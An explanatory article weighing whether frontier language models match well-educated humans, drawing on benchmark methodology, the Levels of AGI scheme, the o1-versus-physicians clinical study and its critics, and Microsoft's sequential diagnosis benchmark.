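# Have frontier language models reached the level of a well-educated human? The evidence from reasoning benchmarks and clinical studies

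## What "well-educated human level" means and what would show it

"Human-level" describes an artificial intelligence (AI) system that performs as well as people on some set of tasks. Since 2024 researchers have increasingly applied the phrase to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after studies in which OpenAI's model o1 matched or outscored physicians on written cases. Some now conclude that the best models have the general intelligence of an educated person. AI with roughly a person's breadth of ability is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) already meet both a basic conversational standard and an expert one, according to Johnson's summary for the University of California. Todd disagrees in *Do we already have AGI?*, on the grounds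 that the models of early 2026 were superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all people at others.

The dispute matters commercially. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raises the question of how such a panel would decide.

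### Models and tests

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the network on text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its numbers whenever it makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for the outputs they want. When given the words "The capital of France is", the finished model continues with "Paris".

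A reasoning model has had further training, much of it on problems with checkable answers, and writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, which takes more computing power per answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then gave each line a strained interpretation to match. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Writing out the steps gave it a chance to reject a poor candidate before answering. Longer chains do not always help, since some stray from the problem or repeat earlier steps.

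Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task used as a proxy for it, and the metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

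Comparing a model with people also requires a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people reached on the same tasks under stated conditions. Entrants to the 2025 AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, averaged 6.24 correct answers, and *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses that average as a baseline. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline.

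Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer tells them apart. Several models now score above 90 on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across dozens of academic subjects, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score on it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical error of that gap. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the five models are level and falls to about 0.02 when the gap is twice the error. They found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks. Saturation is different from reaching human level, because models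 can exceed the human score on a test and still differ measurably from one another.

Two further terms concern what a score means. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A model trained on a published case report that includes the final diagnosis may later name the disease from memory. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Contestants take the AIME without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and Bean and colleagues point out that a high score would not predict performance on larger numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that most researchers report benchmark results as if the results were the capabilities themselves.

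### Which humans?

"Human level" refers to at least four different standards. The lowest is the typical adult, meaning the median member of the population regardless of schooling. The second is the well-educated adult, who has the general knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics that long schooling provides and is used to applying them to new material. The third is the specialist, a trained practitioner working in one specialty, such as an internist making a diagnosis. The highest is all specialists combined, a single system that equals the internist, the tax lawyer and the structural engineer, each in their own field.

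Researchers set their standards at different points on this scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median individual. It reserves "superintelligence" for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and places a system at expert level across many tasks somewhere between the two. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, because many real tasks require knowledge that people acquire at school. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-educated adult as its standard and expressly excludes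 the pooled knowledge of all such adults.

A physician who cannot make sense of a commercial contract would still be considered well educated, because the gap is in someone else's specialty. She meets the specialist standard in medicine but not in law, and she probably reads the contract about as well as the typical adult does. Likewise, a model's failure at expert contract work would not be evidence that it falls below the well-educated standard. The physician could also learn to follow the contract in an afternoon with a patient lawyer. If she could not, that might raise doubts about her general ability.

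A system that beats internists at diagnosis but fails a puzzle most adults solve would meet the specialist standard in one branch of medicine and miss the typical-adult standard on the puzzle. It would be unclear whether that system had reached the "well-educated" level. Failing a single odd puzzle might not mean much, but failing every puzzle of that kind would suggest that the system lacks an ability educated people have.

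Real models have come close to this second case. Morris and colleagues express a model's score as its distance from the human mean in human standard deviations. On the AIME, where the human mean was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2. That is 1.99 standard deviations above the mean, in about the top 3% of entrants. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, the same model scored 41% against a human mean of 64.2%. That is 1.02 standard deviations below the mean, level with about the bottom 16% of people. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the puzzles, above the human mean. So one model can be hard to judge when the next is not, and a verdict on one model does not carry over to another.

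Morris and colleagues add that people's abilities are uneven too. They call a model "jagged" only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human ones. By that definition, the physician's trouble with contracts is an ordinary human weakness, but the puzzle failure counts as jagged because people don't usually have that weakness.

Tools complicate all four standards. A person with textbooks, a search engine and a calculator can do more than the same person without them, and Genewein and colleagues accept that human performance therefore changes with the tools available. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which an AI system outscored generalist physicians on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physicians worked without search, although physicians can look things up at work.

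### The Levels of AGI scheme

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the best-known attempt to define the standard in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They objected that earlier definitions didn't specify which tasks a system should perform or which people it should be compared with. They rate a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance.

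| Level | Performance required | A narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue |
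| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 the team placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, "Emerging AGI". They judged those models competent at writing short essays and simple code, but less than competent at most other tasks. According to Todd, the paper's 2025 update still rated no model as "Competent AGI".

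The percentiles count only people who have the skill in question. For English writing, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English; for diagnosis, it would be people trained to diagnose. If the task list consists largely of professional work, "Competent AGI" means matching the median practitioner in most fields at once. No individual does this, so the standard is closer to the combined ability of all specialists than to that of one well-educated adult. The standard falls towards the typical person if the list consists of letters, budgets and travel plans, because nearly every adult has those skills. Genewein and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the earlier one, cite "Competent AGI" as the source of their own standard but describe it as median human level, without the restriction to skilled adults, so the label now refers to two different standards.

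Morris and colleagues leave the task list to future work. They also do not specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and short of 100%, since individual people are inconsistent too. They consider it simpler to show that a system is *not* at a level, by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. These two rules conflict for the diagnostician that fails a puzzle. Failing one common human task seems enough to deny it the level, yet a threshold below 100% would allow some failures. The scheme does not specify how many are too many.

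### The argument in five premises

The route from test scores to "well-educated human level" runs through five premises.

1. Frontier models score as high as well-educated people on demanding tests.
2. The people who took those tests were a fair comparison.
3. The scores do not come from remembered questions.
4. The scores reflect reasoning and not only wide knowledge.
5. The same level holds across the other abilities that a well-educated person has.

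If a premise is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true, because a model might have the ability even if a given test didn't show it.

The claim about scores would be supported if independent groups reproduced high scores on tests where educated people still make many errors. The claim would be weaker if the results changed a lot when researchers reran the test, reworded the questions or changed the marking. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as that set, and that the party making the claim usually picks the tasks.

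For a fair comparison, Burnell and colleagues recommend giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. Comparing the model with a few hurried volunteers, or with specialists working outside their field and without their usual references, would make it look better than it is. The comparison group can also be too strong. AIME entrants are far better at mathematics than most graduates, so a model that only tied with them would exceed the well-educated standard on that test.

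The easiest way to rule out that a model is remembering the questions is to use unpublished tests or questions written after its training ended. Equal scores on old and new questions would count in the model's favour. A sharp drop on the new ones would count against it, but only if people who took both sets found them equally hard, since otherwise the new questions might just be harder.

Reasoning is harder to isolate. Psychologists distinguish crystallised knowledge, the facts and skills a person has learned, from fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems when learned routines are not enough. Most examinations test both. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the required knowledge separately and adjusting the score for it. Success on problems with rules that are new to the model would support the premise, while a drop in performance as problems became less familiar would undermine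 it. The model need not think as people do. The Levels of AGI scheme assesses only capability, and experienced physicians also recognise many diseases from memory.

Showing breadth requires a profile of many abilities rather than a single score. Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms on each. Scoring above the median on all ten would be strong evidence of human-level breadth. A system far below the median on any of them would probably struggle with some things that most people can do. Todd's list of such things for early 2026 included projects that last more than a couple of days and learning from experience over more than about a week. The scores must also come from the same system. A diagnosis score from o1 in 2024 and a puzzle score from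 a late-2026 model cannot be combined to show that one system has reached the level of a well-educated human.

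## How o1 compared with physicians on written cases

Much of the medical evidence for the first premise, that frontier models score as high as well-educated people on demanding tests, comes from one paper about OpenAI's o1. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 30 April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of physicians on six kinds of clinical task. The model usually scored higher, sometimes by a wide margin, but some of the results are much less certain than others.

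Five of the experiments used o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, and the sixth used the full o1, released that December. OpenAI has since superseded both. Brodeur and colleagues mention o3 as a newer model, but by late 2026 it is also out of date. They expect later models to do as well or better but report no scores for them, so the results are evidence about models from 2024.

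Clinical reasoning is how a clinician gets from a patient's complaint to a diagnosis and a plan. Schaye, Miller and colleagues divide it into steps in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*. A physician gathers information, forms hypotheses and sums up the patient's problem in a sentence or two. She then draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. For sudden chest pain, the list might include a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung and heartburn. She picks the most likely condition and justifies the choice. Finally, she decides on tests and treatment, which is called management reasoning.

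The six experiments cover most of these steps but not gathering information. In each one, the model received facts that someone else had collected and written down.

### Published diagnostic puzzles

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes case records from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital. In each case, an expert physician receives a patient's history and preliminary test results, proposes a differential diagnosis and commits to one answer. The record ends with the confirmed diagnosis. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes the cases as puzzles with enough clues for a specialist to reason towards the diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on them since the 1950s.

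Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview all 143 diagnostic cases from 2021 to September 2024. Two internists, who are specialists in the general medical care of adults, marked each list of diagnoses on the Bond scale:

| Bond score | What the list contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The correct diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close to it, but not an exact match |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped in finding it |
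| 2 | Something related but unlikely to help |
| 0 | Nothing close to it |

A list earns a 5 if the correct diagnosis appears anywhere on it. One patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, which can cause a skin disease called erysipeloid. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reproduces the model's answer. The model listed anthrax first, tularaemia second and erysipeloid third, and the graders gave it full marks.

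o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis in 112 of 143 cases, or 78.3%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the data, was 70.7% to 84.8%. Including lists that had only a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis raises the figure to 97.9%. The correct diagnosis came first in 52% of cases. Accuracy for the same set of answers could therefore be anywhere from about half to nearly all, depending on how much credit near misses and lower-ranked correct diagnoses receive.

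The human comparison covers only 101 of the cases, which McDuff and colleagues had already given to physicians. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critical letter to *Science* by allenlimd that draws on the paper's supplement, reports that o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first in 66.3% of these cases and among its top ten in 81.2%. Across all 302 cases in the McDuff study, 20 American internists listed the correct diagnosis 33.6% of the time without help and 44.5% of the time after searching the internet and medical references. The gap is approximate because the two sets of cases are not identical. Still, o1-preview's top-ten lead of more than 35 points over doctors with search tools probably doesn't come from the choice of cases alone.

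The task was hard for the internists because only 159 of the 302 cases came from internal medicine, and the rest included neurology, paediatrics and psychiatry. McDuff and colleagues also caution that success on these cases doesn't measure how well a physician does the rest of the job, since the journal picks unusual patients and the case record is complete and coherent.

Brodeur and colleagues then compared o1-preview with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on 70 cases. o1-preview's list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. Longer lists do not seem to explain the improvement. In the three examples shown in their preprint, o1-preview listed seven or eight conditions and GPT-4 listed nine or ten. However, o1-preview solved all three of these cases and GPT-4 solved none, so they may not be typical.

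The model also had to propose the next diagnostic tests for 136 of the cases. Graders compared its plans with what the patients' doctors had done and judged 87.5% correct, 11% helpful and 1.5% unhelpful. There was no physician baseline for this task. One of the two unhelpful plans was for a confused patient whose doctors made progress by measuring the ammonia in her blood. The model suggested 20 other investigations but not that one. For a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel inflammation, it listed more than 30 tests and consultations, including a bone marrow biopsy if other results pointed to leukaemia, and the graders still rated the plan helpful.

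### Writing out the reasoning

NEJM Healer is a teaching programme built around simulated patients. The second experiment used 20 of its cases, which had also appeared in an earlier study. MDedge reported at the time that they involved common problems such as sore throat, headache, cough and chest pain. Each case has four stages: the first complaint and vital signs, further questions about symptoms, the physical examination, and test results. The model wrote an assessment at each stage, for a total of 80.

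Two internists marked them on the Revised-IDEA scale, or R-IDEA, which Schaye and colleagues developed for giving feedback to doctors in training. It has ten points:

- up to four for a summary of the patient that includes key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course and precise medical terms;
- up to two for a differential diagnosis with an explicit order of likelihood;
- up to two for supporting the leading diagnosis with facts from the case;
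- up to two for doing the same with an alternative.

Suppose a patient with diabetes has had a hot, swollen knee for one day. The summary "one day of acute arthritis in a single joint in a patient with diabetes" would earn all four points, while "knee pain" would earn little. The writer could earn the other six points by ranking infection above gout and citing two findings in support of each.

The scale measures how well someone displays reasoning. Schaye and colleagues built it by rating hospital notes without the full medical records, and they did not check whether the reasoning was accurate. In principle, a writer could score ten while arguing for the wrong disease. Everyday notes also score well below ten. The 252 real trainee notes they rated averaged 5.75, and they set the threshold for high quality at six.

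On this scale, o1-preview earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 assessments. GPT-4 did so on 47 of 80, attending physicians (fully qualified doctors who supervise others) on 28 of 80, and residents (doctors still in specialist training) on 16 of 72. Chance alone would produce gaps this large less than once in 10,000 tries.

Counting only perfect scores makes the physicians look further behind than they were. *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024) describes the earlier study that supplied the human scores, in which 21 attending physicians and 18 residents each worked through one case. The median score was 9 out of 10 for the attendings, who perhaps lost a point by citing one fact where the scale requires two, and 8 for the residents. GPT-4 had a median of 10 but made significantly more reasoning errors than the residents. Brodeur and colleagues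 used the R-IDEA score as their main outcome, which does not show whether o1-preview made fewer such errors.

For 18 of the cases, physicians had listed the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor must consider from the outset. Using the first-stage information, o1-preview named a median of 92% of them. This was not significantly better than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents.

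### Management and the landmark cases

The paper's widest gap between o1-preview and physicians was in management. Brodeur and colleagues gave the model five written cases based on real patients, each followed by questions about what to do next. A panel of 25 physicians had helped develop the cases and the marking scheme for an earlier trial of whether GPT-4 helps doctors. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians in the earlier trial who used conventional resources, such as internet search and medical reference works. After adjusting for case difficulty, the team estimated the model's lead at 48.4 percentage points, with an interval of 38.3 to 58.5.

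That interval is well above zero, but it comes from only five cases. The preprint had one answer from o1-preview per case and an interval of 31.7 to 66.3 points. For the published version, the team collected three answers per case, and the interval became much narrower. Repeating the questions gives a more precise estimate of the model's score on those five cases, but not of how it would do on others.

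The marking scheme may have favoured the model too. allenlimd points out that graders mostly added points for each item mentioned and took none away for unnecessary ones. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying, offered 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, and so did asking whether the patient could afford food. A physician who named only the three tests the patient most needed would score badly on such a question. However, a question on antibiotics gave zero for clinically wrong choices.

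This criticism probably explains only part of the gap. GPT-4 can also write long answers, but its median on the same cases was 42%, less than half of o1-preview's. A study could settle the question by limiting physicians and models to the same number of recommendations and deducting points for harmful or wasteful ones.

The fourth experiment used six cases from a 1994 evaluation of diagnostic computer programs. Researchers have never released the cases, so that nobody can memorise the answers. Each answer had to give three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The median score was 97% for o1 and 74% for physicians with conventional resources. The physicians' scores again came from an earlier trial of GPT-4.

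Here the adjusted difference was 20.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so the data fit a lead of 40 points about as well as no lead. This is weaker evidence of a lead than the two medians suggest, but it doesn't show that the physicians were as good. GPT-4 had already scored 92%, so o1-preview had little room to improve on it, and six cases are too few to separate systems so close to the maximum.

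### Estimating probabilities

Physicians also have to judge how likely a disease is, and how far a test result should change that judgement. The fifth experiment used five primary-care cases from an earlier survey, in which 553 practitioners (290 residents, 202 attending physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants) estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel had worked out reference ranges from published research. Brodeur and colleagues put the same questions to o1-preview 100 times each.

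The preprint by Brodeur and colleagues gives the figures for four conditions. These are the estimates after a positive test:

| Condition | Reference range | o1-preview, median | Practitioners, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 94.9% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 2.8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 2–11% | 10.9% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8.3% | 90% | 80% |

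When a disease is rare among similar patients, it remains unlikely even after a positive test, because most positive results are false alarms. The practitioners greatly overestimated the probability of disease after a positive test in all four cases. The model's estimates were close to correct for breast cancer and ischaemia, but as wrong as the practitioners' for pneumonia. For urinary infection, its average error was larger than theirs.

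o1-preview had a smaller average error than the practitioners on 11 of the 12 estimates, including those made before testing and after negative results. But the practitioners were often far from the reference, so a model can beat them and still estimate that an infection is nearly certain when the true chance is below one in ten.

### Emergency patients in Boston

The last experiment used records from real patients. The team randomly selected people who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital, and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them. It excludes patients who were treated in the emergency department and sent home.

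Each patient's record provided three sets of notes. The first came from triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor, and included age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and the nurse's own note. The second added the emergency physician's findings, laboratory results and scan reports. The third contained the notes from the ward or intensive care unit at admission. For each set, o1, another OpenAI model called GPT-4o and two experienced internists read the same text and wrote a differential diagnosis of up to five conditions.

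Two other internists had worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including later visits. They scored the lists on the Bond scale without knowing who had written them. To hide the source, the team used software to reduce each answer to a plain list and spell out abbreviations, so that "PE" became "pulmonary embolism". When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of lists and the other for 94.4%. The two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and resolved the rest by discussion.

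The percentages are easier to judge as numbers of patients. At triage o1 scored 67.1% and the physicians 55.3% and 50.0%, which is 51, 42 and 38 people out of 76. The full results, counting lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis, were:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| Admission | 62 | 60 | 53 |

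o1 listed the correct diagnosis for nine more patients than the better physician at triage, eight more after the evaluation and two more at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not the third. The diagnosis could be anywhere on the list of five, so these figures don't show how often it came first. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the paper has no analysis of who those patients were. He said the errors might cluster among older people, those who speak little English or those with unusual symptoms.

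### How firm the comparisons are

The emergency experiment is the only one for which the team recruited physicians of its own. All the other human scores came from earlier studies:

| Task | Cases | Source of the human scores | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference diagnoses | 101 of 143 | 20 internists, earlier study | Large lead on many cases |
| Healer documentation | 20 | 39 physicians, earlier study | Large lead, on how reasoning is presented |
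| Healer "cannot-miss" diagnoses | 18 | The same physicians | No significant difference |
| Management | 5 | 46 physicians, earlier trial | Very large lead on very few cases |
| Landmark diagnoses | 6 | 25 physicians, earlier trial | Interval includes zero |
| Probabilities | 5 | 553 practitioners, earlier survey | Smaller errors on most estimates |
| Emergency diagnoses | 76 | 2 internists, recruited for the study | Moderate lead at two of three stages |

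allenlimd argues that the borrowed scores inflate the gaps, partly because the physicians in the earlier studies answered different cases. That part is mistaken. The model answered cases from those same studies, so differences in difficulty cannot explain its lead on the Healer, management or landmark tasks. The letter is on firmer ground about the marking. In those three experiments the graders scored only o1-preview's answers, which the team then compared with marks that physicians had received years or months earlier. The graders could not have been blind to the source, and a slightly more generous reading of the same marking scheme would have raised the model's score. It is hard to see generosity producing a 48-point gap, but it could account for a few points on the landmark cases, where a few points decide whether the interval includes zero.

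The paper's abstract refers to a baseline of "hundreds of physicians". Most of these people answered the probability questions, and some of those respondents were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The other written-case experiments included roughly 200 physicians in total, counting those who had help from GPT-4. The experiment on emergency patients, which was the closest to hospital practice, had a baseline of two physicians.

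The paper's wording became more cautious between the preprint and the journal. The preprint had "Superhuman performance" in its title and reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The *Science* version drops "superhuman" from both the title and the text. It also adds the limitation that o1 did not show robust improvements over earlier models on the "cannot-miss" diagnoses or the landmark cases. Its abstract still states that the model outperformed the physician baselines in all experiments, but for the landmark cases this is true only in the sense that the model's score was higher.

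### Panthagani's objections

News coverage concentrated on the emergency patients. Fortune's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) placed that achievement "in the ER", and Michigan Public ran a similar headline, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Kristen Panthagani, a physician completing her training in emergency medicine, replied to such headlines the day after publication in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, a post on her newsletter You Can Know Things. She considered the result impressive for an AI model and the study worth publishing, but had three objections to the claim that AI had beaten emergency doctors.

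The simplest objection is that no emergency doctors took part. The two physicians were internists, who rarely see patients at triage and have less practice at diagnosing from a few lines of information. Panthagani notes that they trailed the model at the two stages where emergency physicians usually take the lead, and that the gap closed at admission, which is an internist's normal work. This fits her explanation, but the physicians may also have caught up because more information makes a diagnosis easier for everyone. Brodeur and colleagues stress that the gap was widest where information was scarcest. Testing emergency physicians on the same triage notes would help distinguish the two explanations.

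Panthagani's "biggest frustration" concerned the purpose of triage. An emergency physician seeing a patient for the first time is mainly checking for conditions that could kill the patient. A physician limited to listing five causes of chest pain will include a heart attack even when heartburn is much more likely. The list may be good even if it lacks the final diagnosis, because it covers the conditions that would be disastrous to miss. Panthagani would rather know how often the model misses deadly conditions than how often it names the final diagnosis.

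If she is right, recruiting emergency physicians might have widened the model's lead on the study's own measure, since they would have used some of the places on their lists for unlikely but dangerous conditions. The experiment would need a different score as well as different doctors. The closest result to the score she wants is the "cannot-miss" result from the Healer cases, where the model had no significant advantage, though those patients were simulated.

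Brodeur and colleagues largely concede this point. They write that emergency department decisions often centre on triage, where a patient should go next and immediate treatment, rather than on diagnostic accuracy. They call the experiment a proof of concept for second opinions. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that the press release was "too optimistic" in describing the task as emergency room decisions, but he thought the paper itself was excellent and careful about its claims.

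Panthagani's remaining objection is that the model worked from information that clinicians had gathered. It didn't interview or examine patients, choose tests or decide whom to see first. According to the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, the triage record also included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes included the treating doctors' assessments. Part of the model's task was therefore to judge other doctors' opinions.

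The two internists read the same notes as the model, so the experiment compared them on equal terms, but only at interpreting a written record. An emergency physician who had spoken to the patient would have known things that the record left out. The authors acknowledge that they tested text alone, while clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as a scan or the distress in a patient's voice.

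After the coverage, Adam Rodman, one of the paper's senior authors, defended a narrower claim in an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*. In his view, the emergency results show that the models' diagnostic performance also holds up on real clinical data, which seems right for patients like these 76. Critics of earlier studies could argue that models did well only because someone had tidied the cases for teaching. Rodman did not think the technology could replace doctors. He said models were very good at combining information a physician had selected, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation, but "not at all good" at the rest of a diagnostic investigation, such as examining the patient, searching the medical record and calling people who might know more.

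## Diagnosis as a series of questions, tests and revised judgements

When o1 read the finished case records, someone else had already decided what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. Suppose the record of a woman with a fever and a cough mentions that she keeps parrots. Somebody thought to ask about birds, which can carry a lung infection called psittacosis, and a reader can guess that the detail matters. A model given only the fever and cough has to come up with the question itself.

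Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, argue that tests with complete cases may overstate what models can do, because they don't show whether a model settles on an answer too early, sticks to its first idea or orders every test available. *DxDirector*, a paper about a medical model trained to direct the whole diagnostic process, likewise notes that doctors often start with only a vague complaint.

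### How the benchmark works

Nori and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) to test the working-up of a case. It uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025, from the same kind of hospital conference that supplied o1's diagnostic puzzles. Each case runs as follows:

1. The participant, who may be a physician or an AI system, reads a summary of two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which antibiotics have not relieved.
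2. The participant asks about the patient's history or examination, or orders specific tests.
3. A language model called the Gatekeeper, which has the full case file, returns the findings.
4. The participant asks for more or commits to one final diagnosis.
5. Another language model, the Judge, compares that diagnosis with the published one, and a separate program adds up the cost of the tests and visits.

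Rules written with physicians limit what the Gatekeeper may reveal. It gives a scan result only after the participant orders the scan. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work" but gives numbers for specific ones such as "complete blood count". It does not interpret results or offer opinions.

Participants often requested tests that the patient's real doctors had never ordered. The Gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", from which participants could infer that they had left the path the real doctors took. The team changed the Gatekeeper so that it makes up a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians then reviewed 508 of its responses, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and concluded after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis.

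The Judge marks each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. An answer earns a 4 if it names the right disease but misses a secondary detail that would hardly change the patient's care. This scoring is stricter than the scoring of o1's diagnostic puzzles because only one diagnosis counts.

In the 2025 preprint, the Judge was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that was also one of the systems being tested, so it might have favoured its own answers. To check, the team had physicians regrade 112 diagnoses, half from the best AI system and half from people. The physicians disagreed with the Judge's grades on five, and thought four of those were too strict. The check was small, but it showed no sign of favouritism large enough to matter.

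Costs discourage participants from ordering everything. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions in a row, but ordering a test ends the visit. A participant who asks ten questions, orders a scan and then asks two more pays $600 for two visits, plus the price of the scan. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large American health system. Cost is also a rough proxy for things the benchmark doesn't measure directly, such as delay and discomfort to the patient.

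### A simulated panel of doctors

Microsoft also built a system to take the test. The MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or DxO, is a set of instructions and procedures that sits on top of an existing language model. It has the model play five doctors who discuss the case:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
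- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the current favourite and proposes tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be equally informative, and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After each discussion, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. A budget tracker can show it the cost of the tests it has chosen, so it can cancel some. The same model plays all five doctors, so the panel adds a routine but no medical knowledge.

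The test-chooser has to judge how much a test's result would change the probability of each disease. Suppose two diseases seem equally likely. If a test comes back positive in 90% of patients with the first disease and 10% of patients with the second, a positive result raises the probability of the first from 50% to 90%. If another test comes back positive in 80% of patients with either disease, the probability stays at 50% whatever the result. The second test might be reasonable to order for a patient with those symptoms, but it would waste money here.

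In one of Microsoft's examples, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026) reports in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* that OpenAI's GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. With DxO, the same model linked the bleeding gums to the patient's gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It identified scurvy as a possible cause, and a vitamin C test confirmed the diagnosis.

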